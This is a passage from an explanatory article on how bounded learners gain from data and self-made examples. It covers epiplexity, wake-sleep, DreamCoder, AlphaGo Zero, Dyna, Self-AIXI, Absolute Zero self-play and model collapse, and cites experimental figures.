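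Prequential estimates are typically several times larger than requential ones, but the two mostly rank similar data sets in the same order. Finzi and colleagues found requential coding two to ten times slower. According to *Requential Coding* (2026), it takes about 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training, or extra computation equal to a third of ordinary training if saved copies of the teacher already exist. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses the current loss instead of the final one to choose the most informative data during training.

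Finzi and colleagues used requential coding to compare five billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small images. Text had the most epiplexity and images the least. More than 99 percent of the information in the images was random detail, such as the exact brightness of each pixel.

The estimates for larger data sets come from published scaling laws, which are formulas for how a network's loss falls as it gets more parameters and data. With the figures for language, the prequential estimate for a trillion tokens of text approaches about 90 billion bits, or 11 gigabytes, as computation increases. That is about 3 percent of the total information in the text.

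### Three rules for a row of cells

The clearest experiment uses elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells with values 0 or 1 that all update together at every step. A cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbors. These three values have eight possible combinations, and a rule sets the next value for each one, so eight bits specify a rule and there are 256 rules.

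Finzi and colleagues trained transformers of many sizes to read a row of 64 cells and predict its state 48 steps later. They estimated the information in a data set of 100 million predicted tokens for each of three rules.

| Rule | A cell's next value | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbor | Low | Low |
| 30 | The left neighbor's value, flipped if the cell or its right neighbor is 1 | As high as possible | Almost none |
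| 54 | The cell's own value, flipped if either neighbor is 1 | Medium | High |

Under rule 15, every value moves one cell to the right and flips at each step. After 48 steps on a row that wraps around at the ends, the result is the original pattern moved 48 cells to the right. The networks learned this quickly but made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54, their loss kept falling slowly, because the rule produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide in regular ways. A network that learns these patterns can predict part of the result without calculating every step.

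More computation can make this learned structure unnecessary. In a second experiment with rule 54, some networks predicted the row after 64 steps directly, and others first wrote out every fourth row. With small compute budgets, direct prediction gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity increased with the budget. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply. They had probably learned the short rule itself, which they now had enough compute to apply.

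### Working backward from the result

A model may also need to learn more than is contained in the process that generates its data. Finzi and colleagues quote the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's example of a murder mystery. A reader must solve the crime from the evidence to predict the murderer's name, but the author could choose the murderer first and then write the clues.

They tested a small version of this problem in which a program applied rule 30 four times to a random row of 32 cells. A network had to predict the result from the original row with its first h cells hidden, for h from 0 to 5. With three cells hidden, eight starting rows are possible, so the lowest possible loss is three bits. The networks reached the lowest possible loss for every h, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with h. This growth is consistent with running all 2^h possible starting rows forward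 and discarding those that conflict with the cells of the result seen so far. The estimated epiplexity also rose with h, although the program that generated the data does no such search.

In an easier version, a random table gave the probabilities of moving from each of eight symbols to the next, and the network predicted a sequence of 512 symbols. Epiplexity was highest when the network was given only part of the table. It then had to look up the probabilities it was given and estimate the rest from the sequence. It had to do only one of these when it was given the whole table or none of it.

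The order of the data matters for the same reason. A learner that has seen two prime numbers can predict their product by multiplying, but a learner that sees the product first has to factor it to predict the primes, which is much harder. An ideal observer has essentially the same total loss in either order. Finzi and colleagues prove that for a polynomial-time observer the difference can exceed any fixed multiple of log n, assuming one-way functions exist that map each n-bit input to a different n-bit output.

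One experiment tested the effect of order on records of chess games. One set of networks received the moves and then the final board, which is easy to compute from the moves. The other received the final board first and then had to predict the moves leading to it. With larger compute budgets, the board-first order had both higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. With small budgets the difference disappeared, perhaps because the networks had learned only surface patterns common to both orders.

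Finzi and colleagues then took the networks trained on each order and gave them 50,000 examples of two new tasks. The two networks did about equally well on difficult chess puzzles, but the board-first network was clearly more accurate at judging which side was ahead and by how much.

### How much of the structure is new?

The theorems prove less about structure than about randomness. They show that a short deterministic program can create almost any amount of unpredictability for an observer that must run quickly. The data in the existence theorem do have structure, but the program that generates them already contains the key. Finzi and colleagues think a program's output can probably have far more epiplexity than the program's own length, even for an observer with more time than the program used. They have not proved this, so the case for newly created structure rests on the experiments.

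Those experiments measure what transformers learn, which can be very different from epiplexity as defined. The 100 million tokens in the cellular automaton test make up about 1.6 million rows. Running a rule for 48 steps on all of them takes about five billion cell updates, while training a network with a million parameters on that many tokens takes about 600 trillion operations. A short program that simulates the rule would therefore fit easily within the time limit and predict every row perfectly. By the formal definition, all three rules would have almost no epiplexity or time-bounded entropy.

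Finzi and colleagues list their reliance on one type of network as a source of error, but expect such errors to be small in most cases. Here the error would make up nearly the whole estimate. They also allow the definition to be restricted to a chosen class of models, such as networks that a given training method can reach. The results remain valid under that restriction, as measurements of structure for transformers.

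*A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (2026) raises a similar concern about using estimates of epiplexity to explain how well networks perform on unfamiliar data. It notes that empirical work replaces the formal quantity with scores from restricted classes of models, and it gives a counterexample, in one fixed setup, to the strong claim that these scores explain performance. Its own score also depends on the chosen models. Part of the difficulty is that estimates of epiplexity ignore the later task, whereas other ways of valuing data score each example by how much it helps with a specified task.

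Finzi and colleagues stress that structure may be irrelevant to a given task. In their chess test, the data with higher epiplexity helped with judging positions but not with puzzles. In a larger comparison, they tested ordinary sampling against a method that favors training text on which a language model's loss is falling fastest. This method produced higher estimated epiplexity and better results on later tasks. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the additional structure caused the improvement.

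Researchers also disagree about whether processing "creates" information. *Data Checklist* (2024) holds that it only makes existing information more usable, which is consistent with the data processing inequality. Finzi and colleagues speak of creation because they measure information by what a particular observer can extract. Under both descriptions, processing adds no evidence about the outside world.

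When a learner generates its own data, what it already has matters. If the fast observer had the generator's seed, it could run the generator and predict all million bits. The networks in the rule 54 experiment had the starting row, and the rule is only eight bits long. They still had something to learn, because they couldn't carry out all 48 steps in the time available for one prediction.

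## Why do bounded learners practise on examples they make themselves?

A self-made example is a training case that a learner computes instead of observing in the world. The ideal predictor gains nothing from such cases, but a bounded learner can benefit in at least three ways. It can run a process forward, which often takes little computation, and use the results to learn to infer causes from effects, which often takes a lot. It can search slowly for good answers and train itself to give them quickly. It can also practise with a model of its surroundings while it waits for the next real observation.

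### Working back from results to causes

Factoring, which is harder than multiplying, is a simple example. There are 25 primes below 100. To factor the product of two of them, a learner can divide it by 2, 3, 5 and so on until one of the primes goes in exactly. For 8,633 this takes 24 divisions, because the smaller factor, 89, is the 24th prime. The average over all 325 possible products, including squares, is nine. Alternatively, the learner can multiply every pair in advance and file each pair under its product. Factoring then takes a single lookup. If a division takes as long as a multiplication and a lookup takes almost no time, doing the 325 multiplications first saves time overall after about 36 numbers.

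The learner has made the entries in the table quick to use, but it has learned nothing new about the world, because the rules of multiplication already determined every entry. It could write correct factoring exercises without knowing how to factor, because it chose the factors first and multiplied them to get each question.

A table can't cover large numbers, so the learner would need a rule that also works on products it hasn't made. Some rules are simple, such as that a number ending in 5 is divisible by 5. But if factoring is as hard as cryptographers believe, practice within a realistic time limit won't produce a rule for factoring the products of large random primes. Otherwise, making the examples, training on them and applying the rule would together be a fast method of factoring.

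Hinton and colleagues (1995) built a general training method on the same difference in cost, in *The "Wake-Sleep" Algorithm for Unsupervised Neural Networks*. Their network explains an image by hidden causes, which are layers of units that can be on or off. Generative connections run down from the causes to the image, and recognition connections run up from the image to the causes. Training alternates between two phases:

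- **Wake.** The network receives a real image, and the recognition connections guess its causes. The algorithm then adjusts the generative connections to make these causes more likely to produce that image.
- **Sleep.** The generative connections produce random causes and, from them, an invented image, or "fantasy". The algorithm then adjusts the recognition connections to make them more likely to recover the causes of the fantasy, which it knows because the network has just generated them.

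Working out the causes of an image exactly would mean comparing every combination of hidden unit states. The networks that Hinton and colleagues trained on handwritten digits had 36 hidden units each, which gives almost 69 billion combinations per image. Producing a fantasy, an image generated by the network itself, takes only one pass down the network.

The generative connections are the network's model of what images look like. The algorithm adjusts them only in response to real images, so it never treats fantasies, the images the network generates itself, as evidence. It uses fantasies only to adjust the recognition connections, which apply the model.

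Hinton and colleagues trained ten networks, each on 700 images of a different digit, and classified new images by which network could describe them in the fewest bits. This method misclassified 4.8 percent of the test images, compared with 6.7 percent for choosing the label of the most similar stored image and at least 5.6 percent for a standard network trained with labels. The comparison supports the method as a whole, but doesn't show how much the fantasies contributed. Hinton and colleagues also point out that early in training, the fantasies that the recognition connections learn from are quite unlike the real images.

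### Dreaming up programs

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to writing programs in *DreamCoder*. Each task gives their system a few examples, such as a full name and its initials, and the system looks for a program that produces the right output for each input. It keeps a library of useful functions and gives a higher prior probability to programs that are short when written with them. The library therefore has the role that the universal machine has in Solomonoff induction, except that it changes as the system learns. Each round has three phases:

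1. **Wake.** The system tries candidate programs on real tasks, starting with those that a neural network rates as most probable.
2. **Abstraction.** It finds pieces that the successful programs have in common and adds them to the library.
3. **Dreaming.** It trains the network, half on real tasks it has solved and half on invented ones. To invent a task, it puts together a random program from the library and runs it on inputs taken from the real tasks.

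Abstraction makes the programs shorter, and dreaming leaves fewer choices to try at each step. After training, a typical program for sorting a list contained five function calls. Written with only the functions the system started with, the same program contained 32. If 20 functions were plausible at each step, a search might have to try about 4 × 10^41 programs of 32 calls, but only 3.2 million of five calls. If the network narrowed the choice to five functions per step, 3,125 programs would be enough. (The figures of 20 and five are invented.)

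Ellis and colleagues usually had only 100 to 200 real tasks, which is too few to train a large network. The library can supply any number of invented tasks, but their quality depends on what the system has learned from the real ones. In a test where the programs drew pictures, most of the early invented tasks were simple line segments. After 20 rounds, the invented tasks combined shapes from solved tasks into new figures.

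The random program behind an invented task may be needlessly complicated. DreamCoder therefore solves each invented task by search and trains the network on the most probable solution it finds (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2021). In one test with programs that add ones and zeros, a network trained on the random programs added a pointless zero 32 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent for a network trained on the solutions found by search.

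The published version also includes a test without dreaming. On drawing pictures and building towers of blocks, the full system solved nearly all the new tasks. Without either dreaming or abstraction, it never solved more than 60 percent. This is good evidence that the learned network matters, but weaker evidence that the dreams do, because the version without dreaming had no network and so also lost the training on real tasks. In another experiment, with only 20 tasks, Ellis and colleagues left the network out because they thought it would help little with so few problems to learn from.

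Before training, the system solved 3.7 percent of 108 text-editing problems from a programming competition within ten minutes each. After training on 128 other problems, it solved 79.6 percent, and its average search time fell from 235 seconds to 40.

### Turning search into quick judgment

DreamCoder trains its network on solutions it found by slow search, so that it can find similar solutions faster. The best-known example of this approach comes from the board game Go. Earlier versions of the program AlphaGo began by learning from thousands of human games, according to DeepMind (2017), which built it. AlphaGo Zero instead started with the rules and random play.

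Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the method in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. A neural network looks at a position and gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Training repeats a loop:

1. **Search.** From the current position, the program explores 1,600 lines of play. It prefers moves that have turned out well so far, with a bonus for moves that the network favors but the search has rarely tried. When a line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program averages this value into its estimates for the moves that led there.
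2. **Play.** The program chooses its move according to how often the search visited each one. It continues in this way until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.
3. **Train.** For every position in the game, the program adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its estimate of the winner comes closer to the actual result.

Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 5 percent, but the search finds that it works well and tries it in 800 of the 1,600 lines. The training target for that move is then 50 percent. In similar positions, the next search will start with a higher probability for such moves and can spend its time exploring what follows them. This loop can keep improving the network's choice of moves as long as the search finds better moves than the network does alone.

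AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and 29 million games. Silver and colleagues rated the result on the Elo scale, where a player who is 200 points ahead wins about three games in four.

| Program | Learned from human games? | Searches before moving? | Elo rating |
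|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | No | No | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | Yes | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | Yes | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals online in 2017 | Yes | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | Yes | 5,185 |

Without looking ahead, the network played almost as well as the program that had used search and 176 graphics processors to beat the European champion. The network had therefore learned much of what past searches had found. But with search added, the full program was 2,130 Elo points stronger than the network alone, which corresponds to odds of more than 100,000 to one. Training made search far more effective but did not replace it.

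A player with unlimited time could work out the best moves from the rules alone, but AlphaGo Zero could examine only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. If a game lasts about 200 moves, its three-day training run covered roughly 1.6 trillion lines of play. The network stores a compressed record of the results.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours. Self-play is a way to calculate facts about the game itself, rather than gather evidence about how people play. AlphaGo Zero also learned in a different order from humans. Beginners soon learn about ladders, long capturing sequences that can cross the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

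Its successor, AlphaZero, used one design for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that in chess it examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, the leading conventional program, examined 70 million. AlphaZero was still the stronger player, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), so its evaluation of each position must have made up for examining far fewer of them. In Go, it was slightly stronger than AlphaGo Zero.

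### Rehearsing between observations

AlphaGo Zero knew the rules and could therefore play out any line it liked. A robot in an unfamiliar building has to discover by trial what its actions do, and each trial costs time. In 1990 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed Dyna, a method that gets more out of each trial. After every real step, a Dyna learner does three things:

1. It updates its estimate of how good the action was, using the reward it received and the estimated value of the situation it reached.
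2. It records in a model which situation and reward followed the action.
3. It picks several earlier situations and actions, looks up in the model what followed them, and updates its estimates as if it had just taken those steps again.

A learner walks along a corridor of ten squares and gets a reward for leaving the last one. After each step, it sets its estimate for the square it just left to the reward it got plus its estimate for the next square. All the estimates start at zero, so the first walk changes only the estimate for the tenth square. The second walk changes the estimate for the ninth, and so on. Without rehearsal, the learner needs ten walks, or 100 real steps, to learn that the first square leads to a reward.

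With Dyna, the model contains all ten steps after the first walk. If the learner then rehearses steps at random, each one has a one in ten chance of passing the news back another square. This has to happen nine times, so it takes about 90 rehearsed steps on average. Both learners make about 100 updates, but the one with the model takes ten real steps instead of 100.

The first walk already contained everything the learner needed to know about the first square. Rehearsal only combined the ten separate steps into one conclusion. If someone later blocks the corridor, rehearsing the old steps won't reveal the change, and the learner has to walk there again to find out.

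When real steps are easy to take and computation is scarce, Dyna has no advantage in this example. Its advantage is greatest when the model is accurate and each observation is slow, expensive or dangerous. Rehearsal spreads the model's errors through the learner's estimates as efficiently as it spreads accurate information.

Later systems combine AlphaGo Zero's search and training loop with a learned model. MuZero, for example, learns how its actions affect a game instead of being given the rules. It searches with this model and trains its network to predict the actions that the search favors. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023) observe that such training works well in practice but that there is little theory about when it leads to the best possible behavior, so they studied an idealized version of it.

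### An agent that predicts its own actions

Hutter's agent AIXI discards its earlier planning and starts again after every observation. Catt and colleagues define an alternative, Self-AIXI, which predicts its future actions instead of planning them.

Like AIXI, Self-AIXI has a mixture over environments. It also has a mixture over policies, which are rules for choosing actions, and it updates this second mixture by Bayes' rule on the record of its own past actions. The value it gives to an action a is

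the sum of w(ν) · ω(π) · Q(ν, π, a) over all environments ν and policies π,

where w(ν) and ω(π) are the current weights of the environment and the policy. Q(ν, π, a) is the expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less, if the agent takes action a now in environment ν and follows policy π from then on. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest value.

The chosen action has the highest value of those compared, so by this measure it is at least as good as what the policy mixture would have done on average. The action then enters the record, and the policy mixture assigns more probability to actions like it. The next choice therefore starts from a slightly better prediction of how the agent will behave later. This resembles AlphaGo Zero's loop, with a single step of comparison in place of the search.

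Catt and colleagues prove that the expected gap between Self-AIXI's performance and AIXI's shrinks to zero, under several assumptions. The environment mixture must contain the true environment, and the policy mixture must contain Self-AIXI's own policy. The agent must also be "sensible off-policy". Roughly, its shortfall from the best possible reward must not be much larger after actions it avoids than after actions it takes.

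A small example shows why the proof needs a condition like the last one. Suppose an agent must choose repeatedly between 60 cents in cash and a key to a box with a dollar inside. AIXI takes the key because it plans to open the box. Suppose Self-AIXI's policy mixture gives a probability of only one half that it would open the box if it had the key. It then values the key at 50 cents and takes the cash every time. It would in fact open the box, but it never takes the key, so its record never shows this. The policies that would open the box and those that wouldn't predict its choice of the cash equally well, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights unchanged, and Self-AIXI keeps getting 60 cents while AIXI gets a dollar.

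Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI is sensible off-policy except in some exotic cases, but they have not proved it. The result also initially measures performance by the environment mixture. To extend it to the rewards the agents actually receive, they need the mixture to predict correctly what would follow AIXI's actions, including ones Self-AIXI has not tried.

No computer can run Self-AIXI with mixtures over all computable environments and policies. Catt and colleagues tested an approximation that used context tree weighting, and compared it with a similar approximation of AIXI. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three of the five environments and equally well in the other two.

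### Language models that set their own tasks

In the early 2000s, Schmidhuber explored pairing two learners, with one inventing questions for the other to answer. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a similar arrangement in *Absolute Zero*, with one language model in both roles. The model invents small programming problems and tries to solve them, and a Python interpreter checks the results.

Each problem involves a program, an input and the output that the program produces from it. The model practices three kinds of reasoning:

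- **Deduction.** Given the program and the input, it predicts the output.
- **Abduction.** Given the program and the output, it finds an input that would produce it. If the program squares a number and keeps the last two digits, and the output is 44, then 12 and 38 are both correct.
- **Induction.** Given some inputs and outputs and a short description, it writes a program that also works on examples it has not seen.

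Abduction problems, like the factoring exercises, are easier to make than to solve, because Python can run a program forward immediately while the model has to work backward from its output. Before accepting a problem, the system checks that the program finishes without an error, avoids certain risky functions and gives the same output when run twice.

As a solver, the model earns a reward for each correct answer. As an inventor, it earns a reward that depends on how often it can solve its own problem:

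reward = 1 − (share of attempts that succeed), or 0 if all or none succeed.

If two of eight attempts succeed, the reward is 0.75, and if six succeed, it is 0.25. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favoring problems of moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest reward to a problem that the model solves only once.

The experiment started with a seven-billion-parameter model already specialized for programming. Practising on problems it made itself raised its average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4 percent. The best comparable model trained on problems that people had selected scored 48.6 percent. The model's mathematics score alone rose from 23.9 to 39.1 percent, although it practised only on programming problems.

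Training on self-made problems did worse in some comparisons. When Zhao and colleagues started from a general-purpose model of the same size, their method reached 46.8 percent, while a rival method that started from the same model and trained on 57,000 selected mathematics problems reached 48.6 percent. In mathematics, the best specialist scored 45.8 percent, well above both models that set their own tasks.

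The variety of the problems seems to have mattered more than the reward for inventing them. With the general-purpose model, training only the solver lowered the final score by 1.4 points. The inventor's prompt normally included earlier problems and an instruction to produce something different, and leaving these out lowered the score by 3 points. Practising only deduction lowered it by 3.5 points. Zhao and colleagues ran these tests on only one model because of limited resources.

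The method uses no external data during practice, but the model had already learned from a large amount of human text and code, which gave it the knowledge to invent sensible programs. The gains were larger for models that started with more ability. Programming models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively, while a weaker general-purpose model with 8 billion gained 3.2. The scores don't show whether the models learned new skills or made better use of what they had already learned.

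The Python interpreter plays the same role as the rules in Go. A model that knew Python perfectly could work out the result of each run itself, given enough time. A real model is sometimes wrong about what a Python command does, and then the interpreter's output also corrects its knowledge of the language. In that part of the training, the model learns from observation, even though it wrote the program.

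## When do self-made examples mislead?

AlphaZero could practice safely because the rules of chess are exact, but a learned model of the world may contain errors. If a robot's model of a building leaves out a staircase, the robot can practice walking across that spot in the model a thousand times, and its estimated chance of success can rise each time.

Correct examples can mislead too if they cover too little, like the record of chess games that all start with the same move.

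### How rare cases disappear

Generative models produce text, images or other data. Model collapse is their decline when each new model trains on the output of the one before. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trace it to three causes of error: the samples are finite, the model may be unable to represent the source, and training may not find the best parameters. Finite sampling alone is enough to cause collapse.

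Suppose a source produces one common word half the time and each of 500 rare words one time in a thousand. A model learns the exact word frequencies in a 1,000-word sample from this source. It then generates 1,000 words for the next model to learn from, and so on. Each rare word has about a 37 percent chance of being absent from the first sample, and a word absent from one sample can't appear in any later one. On average, about 316 of the rare words appear in the first sample, 134 in the fifth and 79 in the tenth.

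Each word's expected share never changes, because the rare words that survive become more common. The same drift misled the learner who counted simulated coin tosses as real. Eventually only one word is left, and Shumailov and colleagues show that a word's chance of being the last one equals its original share. Getting down to one word would take well over a thousand generations on average in this example, but more than half of the rare words are gone by the second sample.

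Shumailov and colleagues also tested OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. Each model read blocks of the original text and wrote continuations, and the next model trained on those continuations. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colors. The later models still learned part of the task, but they predicted real text less well than the first. The decline was minor when each round of training also included a random 10 percent of the original data.

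### Keeping the real data

The theory behind these results assumes that each generation's data replace the earlier data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens if the data accumulate instead, using linear regression, in which a model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy examples. Each model labels the same inputs with its own predictions plus fresh noise, and the next model learns from those labels.

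The table gives the expected squared error as a multiple of the first model's error.

| Models trained so far | New data replace old | New data replace old, but each set is larger | All data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | About 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | About 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | About 7.5 | 1.64 |

If all earlier data are kept for training, the newest examples make up only 1/i of the ith model's training set. Their noise therefore moves the estimate only 1/i as far as it would if they were the whole set, and adds 1/i² as much to the squared error. Because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, the total added error stays bounded however many models are trained.

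The first model, trained only on real data, has the lowest error under all three arrangements. The later labels contain no new evidence about the source, so keeping the real data limits the harm but doesn't make the synthetic data useful.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models with 9 to 125 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. Test loss rose when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, and stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated. Larger sets of purely synthetic stories only slowed the rise. In image models trained on faces, however, the error kept rising slowly even when the real pictures stayed in the data. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared.

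### The dispute over collapse

Part of the later disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight meanings of the term in 28 papers. In one experiment with an image model, the error doubled by the fifth round and then leveled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen at all, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the same graph as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

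The OPT-125m experiment is open to the same two readings. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, who discuss an earlier version of it, the perplexity eventually settled 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's. (Perplexity is 2 to the power of the average log loss per token, so a perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens.)

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions unrealistically assume developers will throw away all their earlier data. Two of them also worked on the accumulation paper, so their view of it is not independent. They still consider the loss of rare cases a real threat. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites an argument that languages with little training data may suffer earlier and more severely from this loss.

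Researchers have not settled how much real data is enough to prevent collapse. In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024), Seddik, Chen and colleagues prove that a simple statistical model of language always collapses when trained on synthetic data alone, and they estimate how much synthetic data a mixture can contain without collapse. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) claims that even 1 percent real data changes the outcome qualitatively. But *A Tale of Tails* (2024) cites a test in which the image generator Stable Diffusion collapsed after repeated retraining on data that included only 3 percent synthetic faces. These results involve different models and measures of failure, so they don't directly conflict, but none of them gives a safe proportion for a large language model. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) still describes the conditions for collapse at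 that scale as a subject of ongoing research.

Repeated training on generated data does not always degrade the data. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that generations of simple networks can settle on a structured data set. Its theory does not yet cover the nonlinear networks that people use in practice.

### Plans that exploit a model's errors

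Model collapse can happen without anyone selecting the examples. A learner that searches for the best plan in a learned model has a further problem, because the search favors plans whose value the model overestimates.

Suppose a robot has a familiar plan worth 12 points, and its model predicts this value correctly. It also considers 1,000 unfamiliar plans. Each is worth 10 points, but the model's estimates of them have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of these estimates will typically be about 13.2, so the robot chooses that plan and gets 10 points instead of 12. With only ten unfamiliar plans to consider, it would have chosen the familiar one about four times in five, so searching more plans made its decision worse.

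More rehearsal in the same model can't correct this, but real trials can. About 23 of the unfamiliar plans have estimates above 12. If each trial corrects the estimate for one plan, the robot will return to the familiar plan after about 23 trials.

*Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* reports a related failure, in which a language model's score replaces a simulator. The experiment used two copies of GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters. One copy, the generator, wrote text, and the other, the learner, trained on it. The researchers compared several rewards, adjusting the generator to increase each one.

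When rewarded for text with low perplexity, the generator repeated itself, because repetition is easy to predict. In its final samples, 47 percent of the four-token sequences had already occurred in the same passage, compared with 3 percent in real web text. Another reward depended only on the learner's progress on the newest batch, and it led the generator to produce text close to noise. The original GPT-2 had a perplexity of about 170 on this text, compared with 25 on real text.

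### Choosing examples by epiplexity

The same experiment included a reward based on epiplexity, the structure that a bounded learner can extract from data. In each round, the generator wrote 32 passages and the learner took ten training steps on them. The reward was the fall in the learner's loss on these passages and a sample of earlier ones. Like other estimates of epiplexity, this reward is low for both repetition and noise. After 6,000 rounds, the generator's text still resembled web articles, though its content was often nonsense.

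The researchers then trained each learner further on seven standard tests of language understanding.

| Text the learner had practiced on | Average test score | Perplexity on real web text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9 | 24.7 |
| Text from an unchanged GPT-2 | 76.0 | 26.6 |
| Text from the generator with the low-perplexity reward | 75.9 | 32.9 |
| Text from the generator with the newest-batch reward | 76.3 | 29.0 |
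| Text from the generator with the epiplexity reward | 76.7 | 27.4 |

Practice on text from an unchanged GPT-2 accounts for 2.1 of the 2.8 points gained. The researchers treat the scores as preliminary, because the differences between generators are small compared with the variation between runs. Most of the total gain comes from a single test of whether sentences are grammatical, and the learner without practice had widely varying scores on that test over the three runs. All the learners became worse at predicting real text, including the one with the highest test score.

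A second method uses epiplexity to choose among real texts. It fits a curve to the learner's loss on each source, predicts which sources would add the most epiplexity, and samples those more often. The researchers trained models on about 15 billion tokens from a collection of 30 sources and gave them ten tests. Models with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 43.3 percent with this method, 42.8 with the best earlier method, and 42.2 with sampling by source size. At 124 million parameters, the new method and the earlier one were effectively tied, at 39.5 and 39.4.

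A comparison of five text sources gives some support to the broader claim that data with more epiplexity prepare a model better for unfamiliar tasks. The correlation between estimated epiplexity and test scores was 0.88, but five sources are too few to establish a general rule.

### Self-play that stalls

In the self-play system of Zhao and colleagues, a language model invents programming problems and a Python interpreter reliably checks the answers, but the problems can still become useless. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that the model tends to drift toward trivial programs that return their input unchanged. Similar systems have improved quickly at first and then declined.

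Liu and colleagues used epiplexity to study why. They had three Qwen models generate problems, then trained other Qwen models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the resulting data. The stronger generating models produced data with more epiplexity. As the size of the trained models increased, estimated epiplexity first rose and then fell, which they attribute to larger models memorizing the data.

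They conclude that strengthening the inventor without improving the rest of the system may reduce the learnable information. Their measurements don't show this, because the learnable information fell as the solvers got larger. A very strong inventor might still set problems too hard for its solver to learn from.

In a second experiment, a three-billion-parameter model went through nine rounds of self-play. On problems that require working back from a program's output to its input, the solver's average reward rose from 0.15 to 0.94, while the inventor's fell from −0.15 to −0.46, as expected if the problems were becoming too easy. Epiplexity showed no steady trend. For problems that require writing a program from examples, the estimates in thousands of bits were 76, 77, 459, 460, 77, 77, 462, 77 and 474.

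These figures jump between two levels, as do those for the other kinds of problem. This may be partly due to how they are measured. The method makes several training passes over the data and takes its estimate from the pass that gives the shortest total description. A slight change in the data could lead it to select a different pass and shift the estimate a lot. Liu and colleagues describe their experiments as diagnostic and note that researchers have not yet widely validated epiplexity as a measure.

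They propose that a lasting system should pass the solver's improvements on to the inventor and the checker, increase the model's capacity as the problems get richer, and look for outside information. They did not build a system that does all three.

### When practice helps

A learner that trains on its own answers needs a checker that reliably rejects wrong ones, especially on hard problems. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 2 percent of wrong ones. If the learner is right half the time, about 2 percent of the accepted answers are wrong. If it is right only 1 percent of the time, 10,000 attempts yield 100 right answers and 9,900 wrong ones. The checker accepts 198 of the wrong ones, so about two thirds of the training examples are wrong.

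The tasks must also be neither too easy nor too hard. A learner that always succeeds has no mistakes to correct. With eight attempts at each problem, a learner that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will fail to solve more than 99 percent of the problems.

Finally, the learner needs to keep receiving real data. In the GPT-2 experiments, mixtures with 25 or 50 percent synthetic text gave better test scores than real or synthetic text alone. Old observations may not be enough if the source changes, and the limit that Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved doesn't account for such changes.

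## Is Solomonoff induction a sound standard for real learners?

To judge whether practice has improved a learner, we need some idea of what good prediction is. Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that his theory could serve as a "gold standard" for systems that do induction, even though no computer can calculate its probabilities.

### The case for the standard

Rathmanner and Hutter defend this view by comparing the theory with other ideals that nobody can reach. Perfect chess would require searching every line of play to the end, but programs that search a few moves ahead and then estimate who is winning play very well. Quantum electrodynamics could in theory predict any chemical reaction, but the exact calculations are usually too long, so chemists use approximations. They accept that these ideals are computable in principle, while Solomonoff induction is not, and that useful approximations to it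 may therefore be harder to find. But they argue the difference matters little in practice, since people work with approximations in either case.

Dominance also limits how much any computable predictor can outperform M. This limit is hard to use because nobody can calculate M's loss to see how much a predictor could still improve.

Running more programs for longer brings the estimate of M(x) closer to its true value, but it can make the estimated probability of the next bit worse. That probability is guaranteed to approach the true value only in the limit. This weakens the view, held by some people, that machine learning gradually approaches the ideal as computing power grows.

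### The choice of machine

Every program length depends on the choice of universal machine. The invariance theorem limits how much this matters. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

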